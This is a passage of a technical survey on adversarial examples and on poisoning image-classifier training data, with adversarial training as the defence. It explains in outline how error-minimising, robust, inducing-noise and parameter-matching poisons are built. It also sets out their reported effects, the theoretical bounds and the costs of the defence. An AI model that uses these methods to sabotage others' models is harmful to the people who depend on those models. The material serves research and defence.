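They built two training sets with the procedure behind the "robustified" images, one using the features of an adversarially trained network and the other using those of an ordinary network. The labels therefore corresponded to robust features in the first set and non-robust features in the second. They trained a network on each set with each method, added a linear layer that learned the set's labels, and tested the result on clean images. To compare methods fairly, they divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy on natural images.

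On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 with supervised training but 0.141 with diffusion, while robust features scored 0.880 and 0.861, respectively.

The pattern also held when the perturbations came from networks trained without labels. Training on images perturbed against a contrastive network gave 60.02% accuracy with contrastive learning, 18.71% with supervised learning and less than 14% with the other two methods. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts, each specific to one way of learning.

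This doesn't refute the original claim, which was about predicting labels. A network trained to fill in hidden patches needs colours and shapes, but its training doesn't reward recording a faint pattern that only helps with classification. The linear layer can't use information the network has discarded, so a low score may show only that the pattern didn't help with the training task. Even a ratio of 0.307 means about 25% accuracy for a method that reaches 80% on natural images, well above the 10% expected from guessing.

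The transfer results do require a change to the feature account, though. In that account, attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data learn similar features. If attacks stop transferring when only the training method changes, the data can't be the whole reason, and the training objective must also influence which fragile patterns a network uses. A poisoning victim's model is usually trained with labels, as the crafting model was, so the two models are likely to use the same fragile patterns.

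Li and colleagues also question the robustness of networks trained on robustified images. Under AutoAttack, a collection of strong attacks, one such network was 12.37% accurate at a perturbation budget of 4/255. They infer that the vulnerability comes from both the model and the data. Crawford and colleagues interpret the same weakness differently. They attacked a similarly trained network at 8/255, and 9.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10, so most of the attacks exploited features that the network shared with its copies rather than quirks of its own.

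### A boundary with shallow dents

A geometric theory explains the relabelling experiment without assuming that the perturbations contain features. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, start from the observation that natural images lie on the image manifold, a thin, low-dimensional part of the space of all possible images. The manifold is like a horizontal sheet in the middle of a room, with photographs of cats and guacamole scattered across it. The points above and below the sheet are images that no camera would produce.

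A classifier's decision boundary is another surface in the room. A vertical wall between the cats and the guacamole would be robust, but it would have to bend sharply wherever the two are close together. In the small synthetic examples of Shamir and colleagues, training reached an easier solution. It first pulled the boundary close to the whole sheet, then pressed shallow dents into it so that it passed just below each cat and just above each guacamole. A short vertical move is then enough to cross the boundary, and it looks like noise because it is perpendicular to the directions in which photographs differ.

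We can derive the relabelling result by keeping track of the heights. Let the sheet be at height 0, and suppose the first network classifies everything above its boundary as "cat". The boundary passes under the cats at height $-\epsilon$ and over the guacamole at height $+\epsilon$.

1. The attack moves each cat down to $-2\epsilon$ and labels it "guacamole". It moves each guacamole up to $+2\epsilon$ and labels it "cat".
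2. A second network trains on these points. Its boundary passes $\epsilon$ above the points labelled "guacamole", at $-\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ below the points labelled "cat", at $+\epsilon$.
3. These are the same heights as before, so a clean cat at height 0 lies above the boundary and the second network classifies it as "cat".

Shamir and colleagues don't discuss poisoning, but the same picture can account for it. If the images keep their original labels, the surface stays where it is but its two sides swap classes, and the network classifies clean cats as "guacamole". This conflicts with the paper's passage on adversarial training, in which a new network trained only on correctly labelled adversarial examples gets deeper dents, about $3\epsilon$ below the cats, and still classifies clean cats correctly. The two descriptions can't both be right for one fixed set of images, and the 6.25%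 accuracy that Fowl and colleagues measured supports the swap. The deeper dents better fit adversarial training that keeps recomputing the examples.

### Are the perturbations really perpendicular?

To test the theory on real images, Shamir and colleagues estimated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers (128 for CIFAR-10) and reconstructs the image from that list. An attack restricted to directions along the estimated sheet had to move an image about six times as far as an unrestricted attack, while one restricted to perpendicular directions had to move it only 1% further than the unrestricted attack.

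These results support the theory less than they seem to, because almost any direction in a 3,072-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to a 128-dimensional sheet. A random perturbation has about 20% of its length along the sheet, and the adversarial ones had about 18%. On the other two datasets, adversarial perturbations lay more along the sheet than random ones did, with 27% versus 14% on MNIST and 18% versus 15% on ImageNet.

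The estimate of the sheet is also rough. The autoencoder's copies of CIFAR-10 images differed from the originals by an average of 7.88 in $L_2$ norm, while the adversarial examples differed by only about 0.3. Because the autoencoder's error is so much larger than the adversarial changes, it is hard to tell whether an adversarial example has left the sheet.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) makes a related objection to theories of this type. It argues that deciding whether a natural image lies on the manifold is extremely hard, because lenses and image compression also leave small distortions, and that defences based on these theories have a poor record. Kindermans and Staats therefore made artificial images of curves, for which they know exactly which images the generating process can produce. The task was to tell whether a curve crosses itself.

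After training on 66 million examples, the network classified 98.75% of test images correctly. An attack that changed pixels by amounts too small to see easily reduced its accuracy to 12.86%. When the attack could only bend the curve into another curve, accuracy never fell below 94.8%, and the remaining errors were often hard for people too. This is good evidence that adversarial examples usually leave the manifold, at least for this task. It doesn't show that their perturbations are meaningless, because a cat with faint frog patterns is also an image that no camera would produce, yet the patterns still predict frogs.

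### Where the geometry and the features disagree

Shamir and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary, and suggest that perpendicular directions correspond to non-robust features. This can't be exactly true, because nearby natural images all have the same value along a direction perpendicular to the sheet, so that value can't predict their class. The two accounts are compatible only if the sheet has some thickness and images of different classes tend to lie at slightly different heights within it.

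Two observations favour this amended version over a purely geometric one. First, networks trained on class-targeted adversarial poison develop features that classify clean images well once the last layer is replaced, which would be surprising if the perturbations had no connection with natural images. Second, adversarial examples transfer between networks. Shamir and colleagues leave this open, saying only that the common shape of the manifold may help to explain it. About 2,900 perpendicular directions are available in CIFAR-10, and shared features explain why two networks trained separately would be vulnerable along the same ones.

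Nakkiran's attack is the hardest case for the simple picture, in which images vary along a single direction. His perturbations also carry images across the first network's boundary, so the picture predicts that a second network trained on the relabelled images should recover that boundary. The second network learned the visible shapes instead. A picture with only one direction can't represent the difference between a perturbation that fools most networks and one that fools a single network.

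### Regions that nearly fill the space

A newer geometric account concerns the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from images of pure random noise and changed them until a network classified them as, for example, "cat" with more than 90% confidence. They then estimated the dimension of the resulting set from its variances $\lambda_j$ along its principal directions:

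$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

This equals the number of directions if the set varies equally in all of them. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a single class. If the "cat" region extends in almost every direction, any picture of a dog should be close to it. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, as Salvatore and colleagues had predicted.

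The method may produce part of this result. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network is so fragile that a slight change to noise makes it confidently answer "cat", the changed images are still mostly noise, so their estimated dimension stays high. A robust network requires larger changes, which would lower the estimate. The estimated dimension may therefore be another measure of fragility rather than its cause.

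Salvatore and colleagues also derive the effect of dimension in a simplified model where each region is an ellipsoid. Raising the dimension from low to full reduces the squared distance from a random point to the region from about 500 to about 50. The distance is then still about 7, four times the longest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows. High dimension therefore brings the regions closer together, but in this model they are not close enough to explain real adversarial examples. Closeness alone also doesn't explain why a second network can learn the correct classes from PGD's perturbations but not from Nakkiran's.

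The superposition theory from 2025 could accommodate both kinds. Interference should appear in many networks if it follows from correlations in the data, but in only one if it depends on that network's random starting parameters. One way to test this would be to compare the internal features that PGD and Nakkiran's attack disturb.

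## A two-class Gaussian model and adversarial training as a defence

Adversarial training penalises patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, so it should undo the damage if adversarial poison works by teaching a network such patterns. In 2021, Tao and colleagues supported this defence with a proof, a small statistical model and experiments on six kinds of poison. The proof applies to any poison within the perturbation budget, however the poison works.

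### The bound on clean error

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of clean data and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ the distribution of poisoned data. The ordinary risk of a classifier $f$ is its average loss on clean images:

$$R_{nat}(f,\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(f(x),y)\right]$$

Its adversarial risk on the poisoned data is the average loss after the worst perturbation of each poisoned image $\hat x$:

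$$R_{adv}(f,\hat{\mathcal{D}}) = \mathbb{E}_{(\hat x,y)\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\left[\max_{\|x'-\hat x\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

Adversarial training lowers the second quantity, while the victim cares about the first. The theorem connects them:

$$R_{nat}(f,\mathcal{D})\ \le\ R_{adv}(f,\hat{\mathcal{D}})$$

To prove the theorem, take a clean image $x$ with label $y$ and its poisoned copy $\hat x = x+\delta$, where $\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$. Adding $-\delta$ to $\hat x$ recovers $x$, and $-\delta$ has the same size as $\delta$. The clean image is therefore one of the images $x'$ included in the maximum, so the maximum is at least $L(f(x),y)$. Averaging this inequality over all images completes the proof.

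Suppose the poison raises a pixel's red value from 120 to 128. Adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 covers every value from 120 to 136, which includes the original, so the victim doesn't need to know which way the poison moved the pixel.

If the loss counts errors, the theorem implies that the classifier is at least as accurate on clean images as on poisoned images under attack. A victim can estimate the accuracy under attack without any clean images, but the estimate may be too high because PGD may miss the worst perturbation.

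The theorem guarantees a clean accuracy only as high as the adversarial accuracy that training achieves on poisoned images. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks usually classify about half of new images correctly under attack. If the same is true of poisoned images, the guaranteed clean accuracy is about 50%, far below what the experiments found. A low loss on the poisoned training images also isn't enough for the guarantee, because the network has to resist attacks on new images too. Tao and colleagues leave this problem, robust generalisation, to future work.

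### Choosing the defender's budget

The proof holds only if the defender's budget is at least as large as the poisoner's. With a budget of 4/255, adversarial training would cover only red values from 124 to 132 in the example, which excludes the original 120. A classifier could then resist every attack on the poisoned images and still misclassify all the clean ones.

With a budget of 16/255, the theorem still holds, but the bound may be loose. The classifier must now be correct for values from 112 to 144, even though classifying clean images correctly doesn't require this for most of those values. It may have to stop using useful features to achieve this.

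Tao and colleagues varied the defender's budget on CIFAR-10 against poisons with an $L_2$ norm of up to 0.5. The best budget was about 0.25 for poisons that perturb each image separately and about 0.4 for adversarial and error-minimising patterns shared by a whole class. A budget of about 0.1 removed most of the damage from fixed random patterns. A matching budget of 0.5 protects against the worst possible poison, but smaller budgets work against the poisons that people actually make.

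The kind of change that the defender allows matters as well as its size. Tao and colleagues show this with images that have a handwritten digit stacked on top of a photograph. A zero always goes with a car and a one with a truck. An ordinary VGG-16 reached 99.9% accuracy on this data but 49.1% when the digits no longer matched the photographs, so it had ignored the photographs. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training in which the attack could change any pixel value by up to 0.3, but accuracy was still only 51.6%. Tao and colleagues let the attack change the digit completely but not the photograph, and accuracy rose to 91.2%. The digit is far too visible to be a poison, but adversarial training against a poison also has to allow the changes that remove the shortcut.

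### One strong feature and many weak ones

The theorem does not explain which features the victim learns. For that, Tao and colleagues use a model with two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input has $d+1$ features that vary independently around their class averages:

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I),\qquad \mu = (1,\eta,\ldots,\eta)$$

The first feature is robust because its average is 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The other $d$ features have averages of only $\eta$ and $-\eta$. They are non-robust because the attacker can shift each feature by up to $2\eta$, which is enough to turn an average of $\eta$ into $-\eta$.

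A linear classifier with weights $w$ answers $+1$ when $w^{\top}x$ is positive. For an input of class $y$, the quantity $y\,w^{\top}x$ has a normal distribution with mean $w^{\top}\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$. The classifier is right when this quantity is positive, so its accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{w^{\top}\mu}{\sigma\|w\|}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The best weights for any such dataset are the class averages in that dataset. Clean training therefore gives $w=\mu$.

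The poisoner has two obvious options. One is to reverse the non-robust features, so that the training averages become $(1,-\eta,\ldots,-\eta)$. This corresponds to error-maximising noise, because each input moves towards the other class. The other is to strengthen them, giving $(1,3\eta,\ldots,3\eta)$. This corresponds to error-minimising noise, because each input becomes a clearer example of its own class. The accuracies on clean data are then:

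- clean training: $\Phi\left(\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}\,/\,\sigma\right)$
- reversed features: $\Phi\left(\dfrac{1-d\eta^2}{\sigma\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}}\right)$
- strengthened features: $\Phi\left(\dfrac{1+3d\eta^2}{\sigma\sqrt{1+9d\eta^2}}\right)$
- robust feature alone: $\Phi(1/\sigma)$

Tao and colleagues illustrate the model with $\sigma=1$ and $\eta=0.01$. With these values and 40,000 non-robust features, $d\eta^2$ is 4. For a classifier trained on reversed features, the formula gives $(1-4)/\sqrt5 = -1.34$, which corresponds to an accuracy of 9.0%.

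| Training data | 1,000 weak features | 10,000 weak features | 40,000 weak features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.3% | 92.1% | 98.7% |
| Weak features reversed | 80.5% | 50.0% | 9.0% |
| Weak features strengthened | 82.7% | 89.7% | 98.4% |
| Robust feature alone | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The attack shifts each feature by 0.02, while the feature itself varies with a standard deviation of 1. No single shift is noticeable, but 40,000 of them reduce the accuracy from 98.7% to 9.0%. Accuracy drops below chance once there are more than 10,000 weak features, because together they outweigh the robust one. The model thus reproduces the most surprising property of adversarial poison, below-chance accuracy, even though the robust feature still predicts the label.

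Strengthening the features does much less harm. It makes the classifier give the weak features three times their proper weight, so their random variation has too much influence, but the features still indicate the correct class in clean data. With $\sigma=1$, accuracy falls by at most about 3.5 percentage points for any number of features.

Real error-minimising noise is far more harmful than that, and cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 19.93%. The Gaussian model gives the right order of severity but a poor estimate of the size of the harm. One likely reason is that its classifier always weighs all the features together, while a deep network can rely almost entirely on one easy cue. Tao and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the patterns in helpful noise are rare in clean images. In the Gaussian model, every clean input contains them.

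### How adversarial training changes the weights

An attacker with budget $b$ does the most damage to a linear classifier by shifting every feature by $b$ against the sign of its weight. If the training averages are $m_i$, the attack changes the classifier's average score to

$$\sum_i w_i m_i - b\sum_i |w_i|$$

A feature can add at most $|w_i|\,(|m_i|-b)$ to this score. If $|m_i| < b$, any weight on the feature makes the classifier worse under attack, so the best weight is zero. Otherwise, the best weight is proportional to the average moved towards zero by $b$. Adversarial training in this model is therefore equivalent to shrinking every average by $b$, stopping at zero, and then training as usual.

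With $b=2\eta=0.02$, this gives the two results that Tao and colleagues prove. If the poisoner reversed the weak features, their averages shrink from −0.01 to zero, and the classifier uses only the robust feature. Its accuracy on clean data is 84.1%, well below the 98.7% from clean training with 40,000 features but far above 9.0%. If the poisoner strengthened the weak features, their averages shrink from 0.03 to their original value of 0.01. The robust feature's average shrinks only from 1 to 0.98, so the weights are almost the same as after clean training, and accuracy returns to 92.1% with 10,000 features and 98.7% with 40,000.

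The model also illustrates the risk bound. After ordinary training on 40,000 reversed features, the classifier scores 98.7% on the poisoned data, so its training looks successful. Under an attack of size 0.02 on the same data, it scores 8.8%. It scores 9.0% on clean data, which is slightly higher and so consistent with the bound. The classifier that uses only the robust feature scores 83.6% under the same attack on the poisoned data and 84.1% on clean data.

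The shrinking rule implies that a training budget of 0.01, half the poisoner's 0.02, would remove the reversed features. This fits the CIFAR-10 result for per-image adversarial poison, where the best budget was also half the poisoner's. The Gaussian model doesn't fit the result for per-image error-minimising noise. The best budget there was again about half the poisoner's, but restoring the original weights in the model takes almost the full 0.02.

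### Six poisons on CIFAR-10

Tao and colleagues tested DeepConfuse and five simpler poisons. Four of the simpler poisons used error-maximising or error-minimising perturbations, computed against an already trained network either for each image or for each class. The fifth was a fixed random pattern for each class. The table shows clean test accuracy for a ResNet-18 when poisoner and defender both had a budget of 8/255.

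| Training data | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| DeepConfuse | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |
| Class-targeted adversarial examples | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Error-minimising noise, per image | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| Class-targeted perturbation, per class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| Error-minimising noise, per class | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
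| Random pattern, per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

Adversarial training reached at least 82.84% accuracy on every poison, no more than 2.4 points below its accuracy on clean data. Two poisons gave slightly higher accuracy than the clean images, but Tao and colleagues ran each experiment once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

The middle column shows whether random perturbations work as well as the worst-case ones. Adding fresh random noise within the same budget during training hardly helped. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the poison, so the noise removes very little of it, whereas PGD finds the direction that cancels it.

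Tao and colleagues computed the per-image error-minimising noise in this table against a fixed network trained on clean images. It is much weaker than the noise used by Huang and colleagues. Fowl and colleagues note that adversarial training also works against the stronger noise.

The defence also helped in a task without human labels. Tao and colleagues trained networks to recognise whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, then reused the learned features for classification. Poisoning the rotation task produced poor features, and adversarial training improved the features for every poison they tested.

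### Other defences against adversarial poison

Fowl and colleagues tested seven defences on class-targeted adversarial poison with a budget of 8/255. An undefended ResNet-18 scored 7.25% after training on this poison and 94.56% after training on clean images.

| Defence | What it does during training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Perturbs each image to raise the current loss | 83.01% |
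| Differentially private training | Limits the size of gradients and adds noise to them | 24.61% |
| Mixup | Blends two images and their labels | 15.86% |
| Gaussian smoothing | Blurs each image slightly | 11.94% |
| CutMix | Pastes part of one image into another | 10.09% |
| Cutout | Removes part of each image | 8.11% |
| Random noise | Adds noise within the poison's budget | 6.55% |

Adversarial training is the only one of the seven defences that produced a usable classifier. Differentially private training came second, but the resulting network still got three quarters of its answers wrong. Differentially private training limits how much any single training image can influence the network, which makes sense when the poisoner controls a few images. Here every image is poisoned, and images of the same class carry related patterns, so the network still learns these patterns from thousands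 of images even when each has limited influence.

The four methods that cut, blend or blur images fail because they leave part or all of the poison in place, and what remains still predicts the label. The poisoner had also designed the perturbations to withstand random shifts and flips, but not for cutting, blending or blurring. Compression, purification and newer augmentations do better against some poisons.

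### What the defence costs

The defended network's accuracy of 83.01% is 11.6 points below what ordinary training reaches on clean images. Most of this loss comes from the defence, since adversarial training on clean images reached only 85.18% in Tao and colleagues' experiments. The poison accounts for only about two points.

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy much more on harder datasets. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 on ImageNet whose accuracy on clean images was 76.13% with ordinary training and 47.91% with adversarial training. They expect a further drop if the training data are poisoned. Adversarial training also takes more computation. Tao and colleagues use seven PGD steps, so each update needs seven gradients for the attack and one for the network, about eight times the usual number.

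Adversarial training seems to reduce accuracy less when the victim chooses a smaller perturbation budget. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) trained networks with budgets of 0 to 4/255 on poisons made with a budget of 8/255. With a training budget of 1/255, a ResNet-18 reached 92.16% on CIFAR-10 with adversarial poison, 2.5 points below ordinary training on clean images. On 100 classes of ImageNet, it reached 75.14%, compared with 9.10% for ordinary training on the poison and 80.66% for ordinary training on clean images.

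These results weaken the argument that adversarial training reduces accuracy too much to be a practical defence against adversarial poison. Fu and colleagues' poison was weaker than the original, leaving an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 22.51% accuracy instead of 7.25%, so the strongest version might require a slightly larger budget. Even so, the recovery is what the feature account predicts.

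### Robust error-minimising noise

Error-minimising noise withstands small defensive budgets better, and Fu and colleagues set out to make it stronger still. During adversarial training, PGD raises the loss that ordinary error-minimising noise had lowered, so the network still has something to learn from the picture. Fu and colleagues therefore looked for noise that keeps the loss low even after an attack:

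$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \min_{\|\delta_i^u\|\le\rho_u}\ \max_{\|\delta_i^a\|\le\rho_a}\ L(\theta,\ x_i+\delta_i^u+\delta_i^a,\ y_i)$$

The perturbation $\delta_i^u$ is the poison, and $\delta_i^a$ imitates the defender's attack. At each step, the poisoner runs PGD to find the attack that raises the loss most, then changes the poison to lower the loss under that attack. The poisoner also averages each step over several random crops and flips. This averaging is essential. A network trained with a budget of 2/255 reached 91.69% accuracy without it and 25.41% with it.

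The table shows clean accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Every poison has a budget of 8/255, and the robust noise in the last column is designed to withstand an attack of up to 4/255.

| Defender's budget | Clean data | Adversarial poison | Error-minimising noise | Robust error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66% | 22.51% | 13.20% | 27.09% |
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 92.16% | 22.08% | 28.21% |
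| 2/255 | 92.37% | 90.53% | 71.43% | 30.69% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 89.55% | 87.71% | 35.80% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.02% | 88.62% | 48.16% |

The robust noise remains effective at adversarial-training budgets that make the other two poisons ineffective. This does not contradict the theorem, because its guarantee applies only once the defender's budget equals the poison's, and the largest defence budget in the table is half the poison's.

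Fu and colleagues derive this limit themselves. If $\rho_u\le\rho_a$, setting the attack to $\delta_i^a=-\delta_i^u$ removes the poison completely. The loss after the worst attack is then at least the loss on the clean image, and no poison can push it below that. This is the same argument as for the risk bound, applied to one image. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend a poison budget larger than the defender's.

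A poisoner can't enforce that condition after publishing the data, because the victim trains later and can raise the budget to 8/255. Doing so lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by about nine points compared with ordinary training, so the robust noise makes the victim lose more accuracy but doesn't rule out the defence.

The effect of the robust noise also depends on the network. With a defender's budget of 4/255, the noise limited a ResNet-50 to 40.65% accuracy and a VGG-16 to 65.23%, but a DenseNet-121 reached 81.48%, less than two points below its accuracy on clean data. Fu and colleagues don't know why, though they point out that the DenseNet-121 also did worse than the other networks on clean images.

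### Inducing noise

Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, based their poison on error-maximising noise instead. They reasoned that the poison should carry robust features, since adversarial training discards non-robust ones, so they computed it against an adversarially trained network.

The choice of target class also mattered. Wang and colleagues found that the poison failed when the target was random, the least likely class or the most easily confused class. Under each of these rules, two images of the same class can have different targets. The poison worked when every image of a class moved towards the same target, either the next class in a fixed order or a paired class, with each class in the pair serving as the other's target. As with normally trained models, the added pattern has to correspond consistently to the label.

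The final method starts with an untrained network. It repeatedly perturbs the training images towards their target classes, then adversarially trains the network to assign the perturbed images to those classes. It stops when the network assigns enough of the images to their targets, usually within five rounds. The poisoned images then carry patterns of their target classes that survive an attack.

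On CIFAR-10, adversarial training on this poison gave 56.52% accuracy on clean test images and 0.57% under attack, compared with 85.14% and 51.71% after adversarial training on clean data. The network still classified more than 90% of the poisoned training images correctly under attack, so it would look unusually robust to a victim watching the training.

If the poison had stayed within the defender's budget, then by the theorem, accuracy on the clean originals of the training images would also have been above 90%. A clean test accuracy of 56.52% would then mean a very large gap between training and test accuracy. The more natural explanation is that the poison exceeded the budget, and Wang and colleagues describe their perturbations as relatively large. They also repeated the experiment with two smaller and two larger defensive budgets.

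| Defender's budget | Clean accuracy, clean training data | Clean accuracy, inducing noise |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 92.62% | 18.05% |
| Second smallest | 90.17% | 22.16% |
| Usual | 85.14% | 56.52% |
| Second largest | 67.94% | 67.36% |
| Largest | 34.50% | 32.53% |

When the victim trains with the second-largest budget, the poison lowers accuracy by less than one point, as the theorem suggests it should when the budget is large enough. But choosing this budget already lowers accuracy by 17 points compared with the usual one. The poisoner can therefore still force the victim to accept a poor classifier, but has to change the images more visibly to do so.

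These results may also help explain why the poison that Fowl and colleagues made from an adversarially trained network was weak. Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation budget. An attack limited to perturbations of 8/255 can hardly add patterns that resist changes of 8/255, but an attack allowed larger perturbations can. The earlier poison may therefore have been weak because of its small budget as well as the kind of feature it contained.

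### Poison that lowers robustness and raises accuracy

The theorem limits how much the poison can reduce clean accuracy. It doesn't guarantee that the network will resist attacks at test time, which is the usual reason for adversarial training. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) exploited this gap in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* with what they call a stability attack.

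In the Gaussian model, such an attack could strengthen every feature by 0.02, raising the training averages to 1.02 for the robust feature and 0.03 for each weak one. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 shrinks them to 1 and 0.01, their values in the clean data. The victim therefore ends up with the classifier that ordinary training on clean data would have produced. With 40,000 weak features, this classifier scores 98.7% on clean data but only 8.8% under a test-time attack of size 0.02. A classifier that used only the robust feature would have scored 83.6% under the same test-time attack.

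The problem does not show up during training. On the poisoned data, the classifier also scores 98.7% under attack, because the strengthened features still indicate the correct class after a shift of 0.02. Clean accuracy is the same, so the bound holds with equality.

On real images, Tao and colleagues adversarially trained a network with a budget of 2/255, which made it slightly robust, and made error-minimising noise against it. The victim then trained adversarially with a budget of 8/255, the same as the poison's. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

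| CIFAR-10 training data | Defender's budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Adversarial poison | 8/255 | 77.35% | 46.13% |
| Error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues | 8/255 | 83.67% | 47.25% |
| Stability attack | 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| Stability attack | 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

The stability attack raised accuracy on clean images by almost six points and lowered accuracy under attack by more than eleven. On three other image datasets, clean accuracy rose by two to seven points and accuracy under attack fell by about six to fifteen. The Gaussian model predicts both changes, because a network that keeps using non-robust features is more accurate on clean images and easier to fool.

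Adversarial poison hardly affected robustness, which fits the Gaussian model, where the victim keeps only the robust feature. Error-maximising noise, the more harmful kind under ordinary training, is therefore the less harmful kind under adversarial training.

A larger training budget restores the robustness. In the Gaussian example, a budget of 0.03 removes all weight from the weak features, while any smaller budget leaves some weight on all of them. For any data, a training budget twice the poisoner's is enough to guarantee that the adversarial risk on the poisoned data is an upper bound on the adversarial risk on the clean data. For example, if the poison raises a pixel from 120 to 128 and a test-time attacker lowers the original pixel to 112, the two values are 16 apart, so a training budget of 16/255 covers both changes.

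In practice, training budgets of 12/255 to 14/255 worked best on CIFAR-10, depending on the version of adversarial training. With 14/255, the victim's accuracy under attack was slightly higher than after training on clean data with the usual budget, and its clean accuracy was about two points lower. A victim who doesn't know the poisoner's budget would have to find the right value by repeating a training run that already takes a lot of compute.

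## Protecting published images with poison

Much of the research on availability attacks proposes them as a way to protect published images. In this case, the poisoner owns the images, and the victim scrapes them from the web and trains on them without permission.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective uses, write the owner's problem as two conditions on the published image $\tilde x$:

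$$d(x,\tilde x)\le\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad F(g(\tilde x))\ne y$$

The first condition keeps the published image $\tilde x$ close to the original $x$, so that it is still worth looking at. In the second, $F$ is the scraper's use of the image, $y$ is the result the scraper wants, and $g$ is any change made to the image before that use, such as compression. The owner has to choose $\tilde x$ before the scraper chooses $g$ and $F$.

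Adversarial poison can meet the first condition fairly well, but the second is much harder to meet. With a budget of 4/255, half the usual size, the class-targeted attack of Fowl and colleagues still cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.79% on CIFAR-10 and 3.57% on ImageNet. The untargeted attack was weaker, leaving accuracy at 40.14% on CIFAR-10 and 45.07% on ImageNet.

### Fifty protected faces

Fowl and colleagues ran a face recognition test in which they protected only some people's photographs. They used WebFace, a collection of photographs of 10,575 people, and kept a fifth of the images for testing. They picked 50 people at random and perturbed their training photographs with the class-targeted attack, using a budget of 8/255 and a crafting model already trained on WebFace. They left everyone else's photographs clean and trained a new network on all the training photographs.

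| Protection of the 50 people | Average accuracy on their clean photographs |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Error-minimising noise | 16% |
| Class-targeted adversarial poison | 8% |

The protected people made up less than 0.5% of the identities, so nearly all the training data were clean. The poison still worked because no clean photograph was labelled with a protected person's name. The network could therefore fit the training data without learning to recognise these people in unperturbed photographs.

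The protection wasn't complete, though. The network still recognised about one clean photograph in twelve, far more than it would have by guessing among 10,575 people. The test also didn't cover the common situation in which a friend posts an unprotected photograph and tags the person in it.

### Clean images from other sources

Fowl and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to measure the effect of clean data. They left a share of each training set clean and poisoned the rest with a budget of 8/255. For comparison, they trained other networks on the clean share alone.

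| Clean share | CIFAR-10, clean share alone | CIFAR-10, with the poisoned rest | ImageNet, clean share alone | ImageNet, with the poisoned rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

With 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, adding the 45,000 poisoned ones raised accuracy by 3.0 points. Another 5,000 clean images would have raised it by 5.6 points. At that rate, the 45,000 poisoned images helped about as much as 2,700 clean ones. When at least half of the images were clean, the poisoned ones slightly lowered accuracy.

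The poison nearly succeeds if the owner wants to keep a scraper from benefiting from the images, but it fails if the owner wants to ruin the scraper's model, because 10% clean training data is enough to defeat it.

Dilution alone doesn't explain such a quick recovery. In the earlier illustration with a linear classifier that averages its training images, leaving a share $c$ of them clean changes the poisoned weights to

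$$w' = \left(1-(1-c)\frac{\epsilon}{\|w\|}\right)w$$

With the illustration's values, $\|w\| = 0.28$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the averaging classifier is right only when more than about 44% of the images are clean. The deep network needed no more than 10% clean images. Unlike the averaging classifier, it went on training until it fitted individual images. A clean frog labelled "frog" and a poisoned cat labelled "cat" both contain frog patterns, so a network that has to fit both must tell them apart by their visible shape.

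### An attack designed for mixed data

*Beyond Full Poisoning* gives a reason why the usual two-level objective fails on mixed data. The poisoner tries to raise the loss on clean images, but the scraper also trains on clean images from the same distribution, which lowers that loss.

Its alternative, the Parameter Matching Attack, gives the poisoner a different goal. The owner trains two networks side by side, using a sample of other clean images to stand in for whatever clean data the scraper may have:

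1. The first network trains on the clean sample and on the owner's images with random wrong labels, so it becomes a bad classifier.
2. The second network trains on the clean sample and on the owner's perturbed images with correct labels.
3. After each training step, the owner adjusts the perturbations to bring the second network's parameters closer to those of the first.

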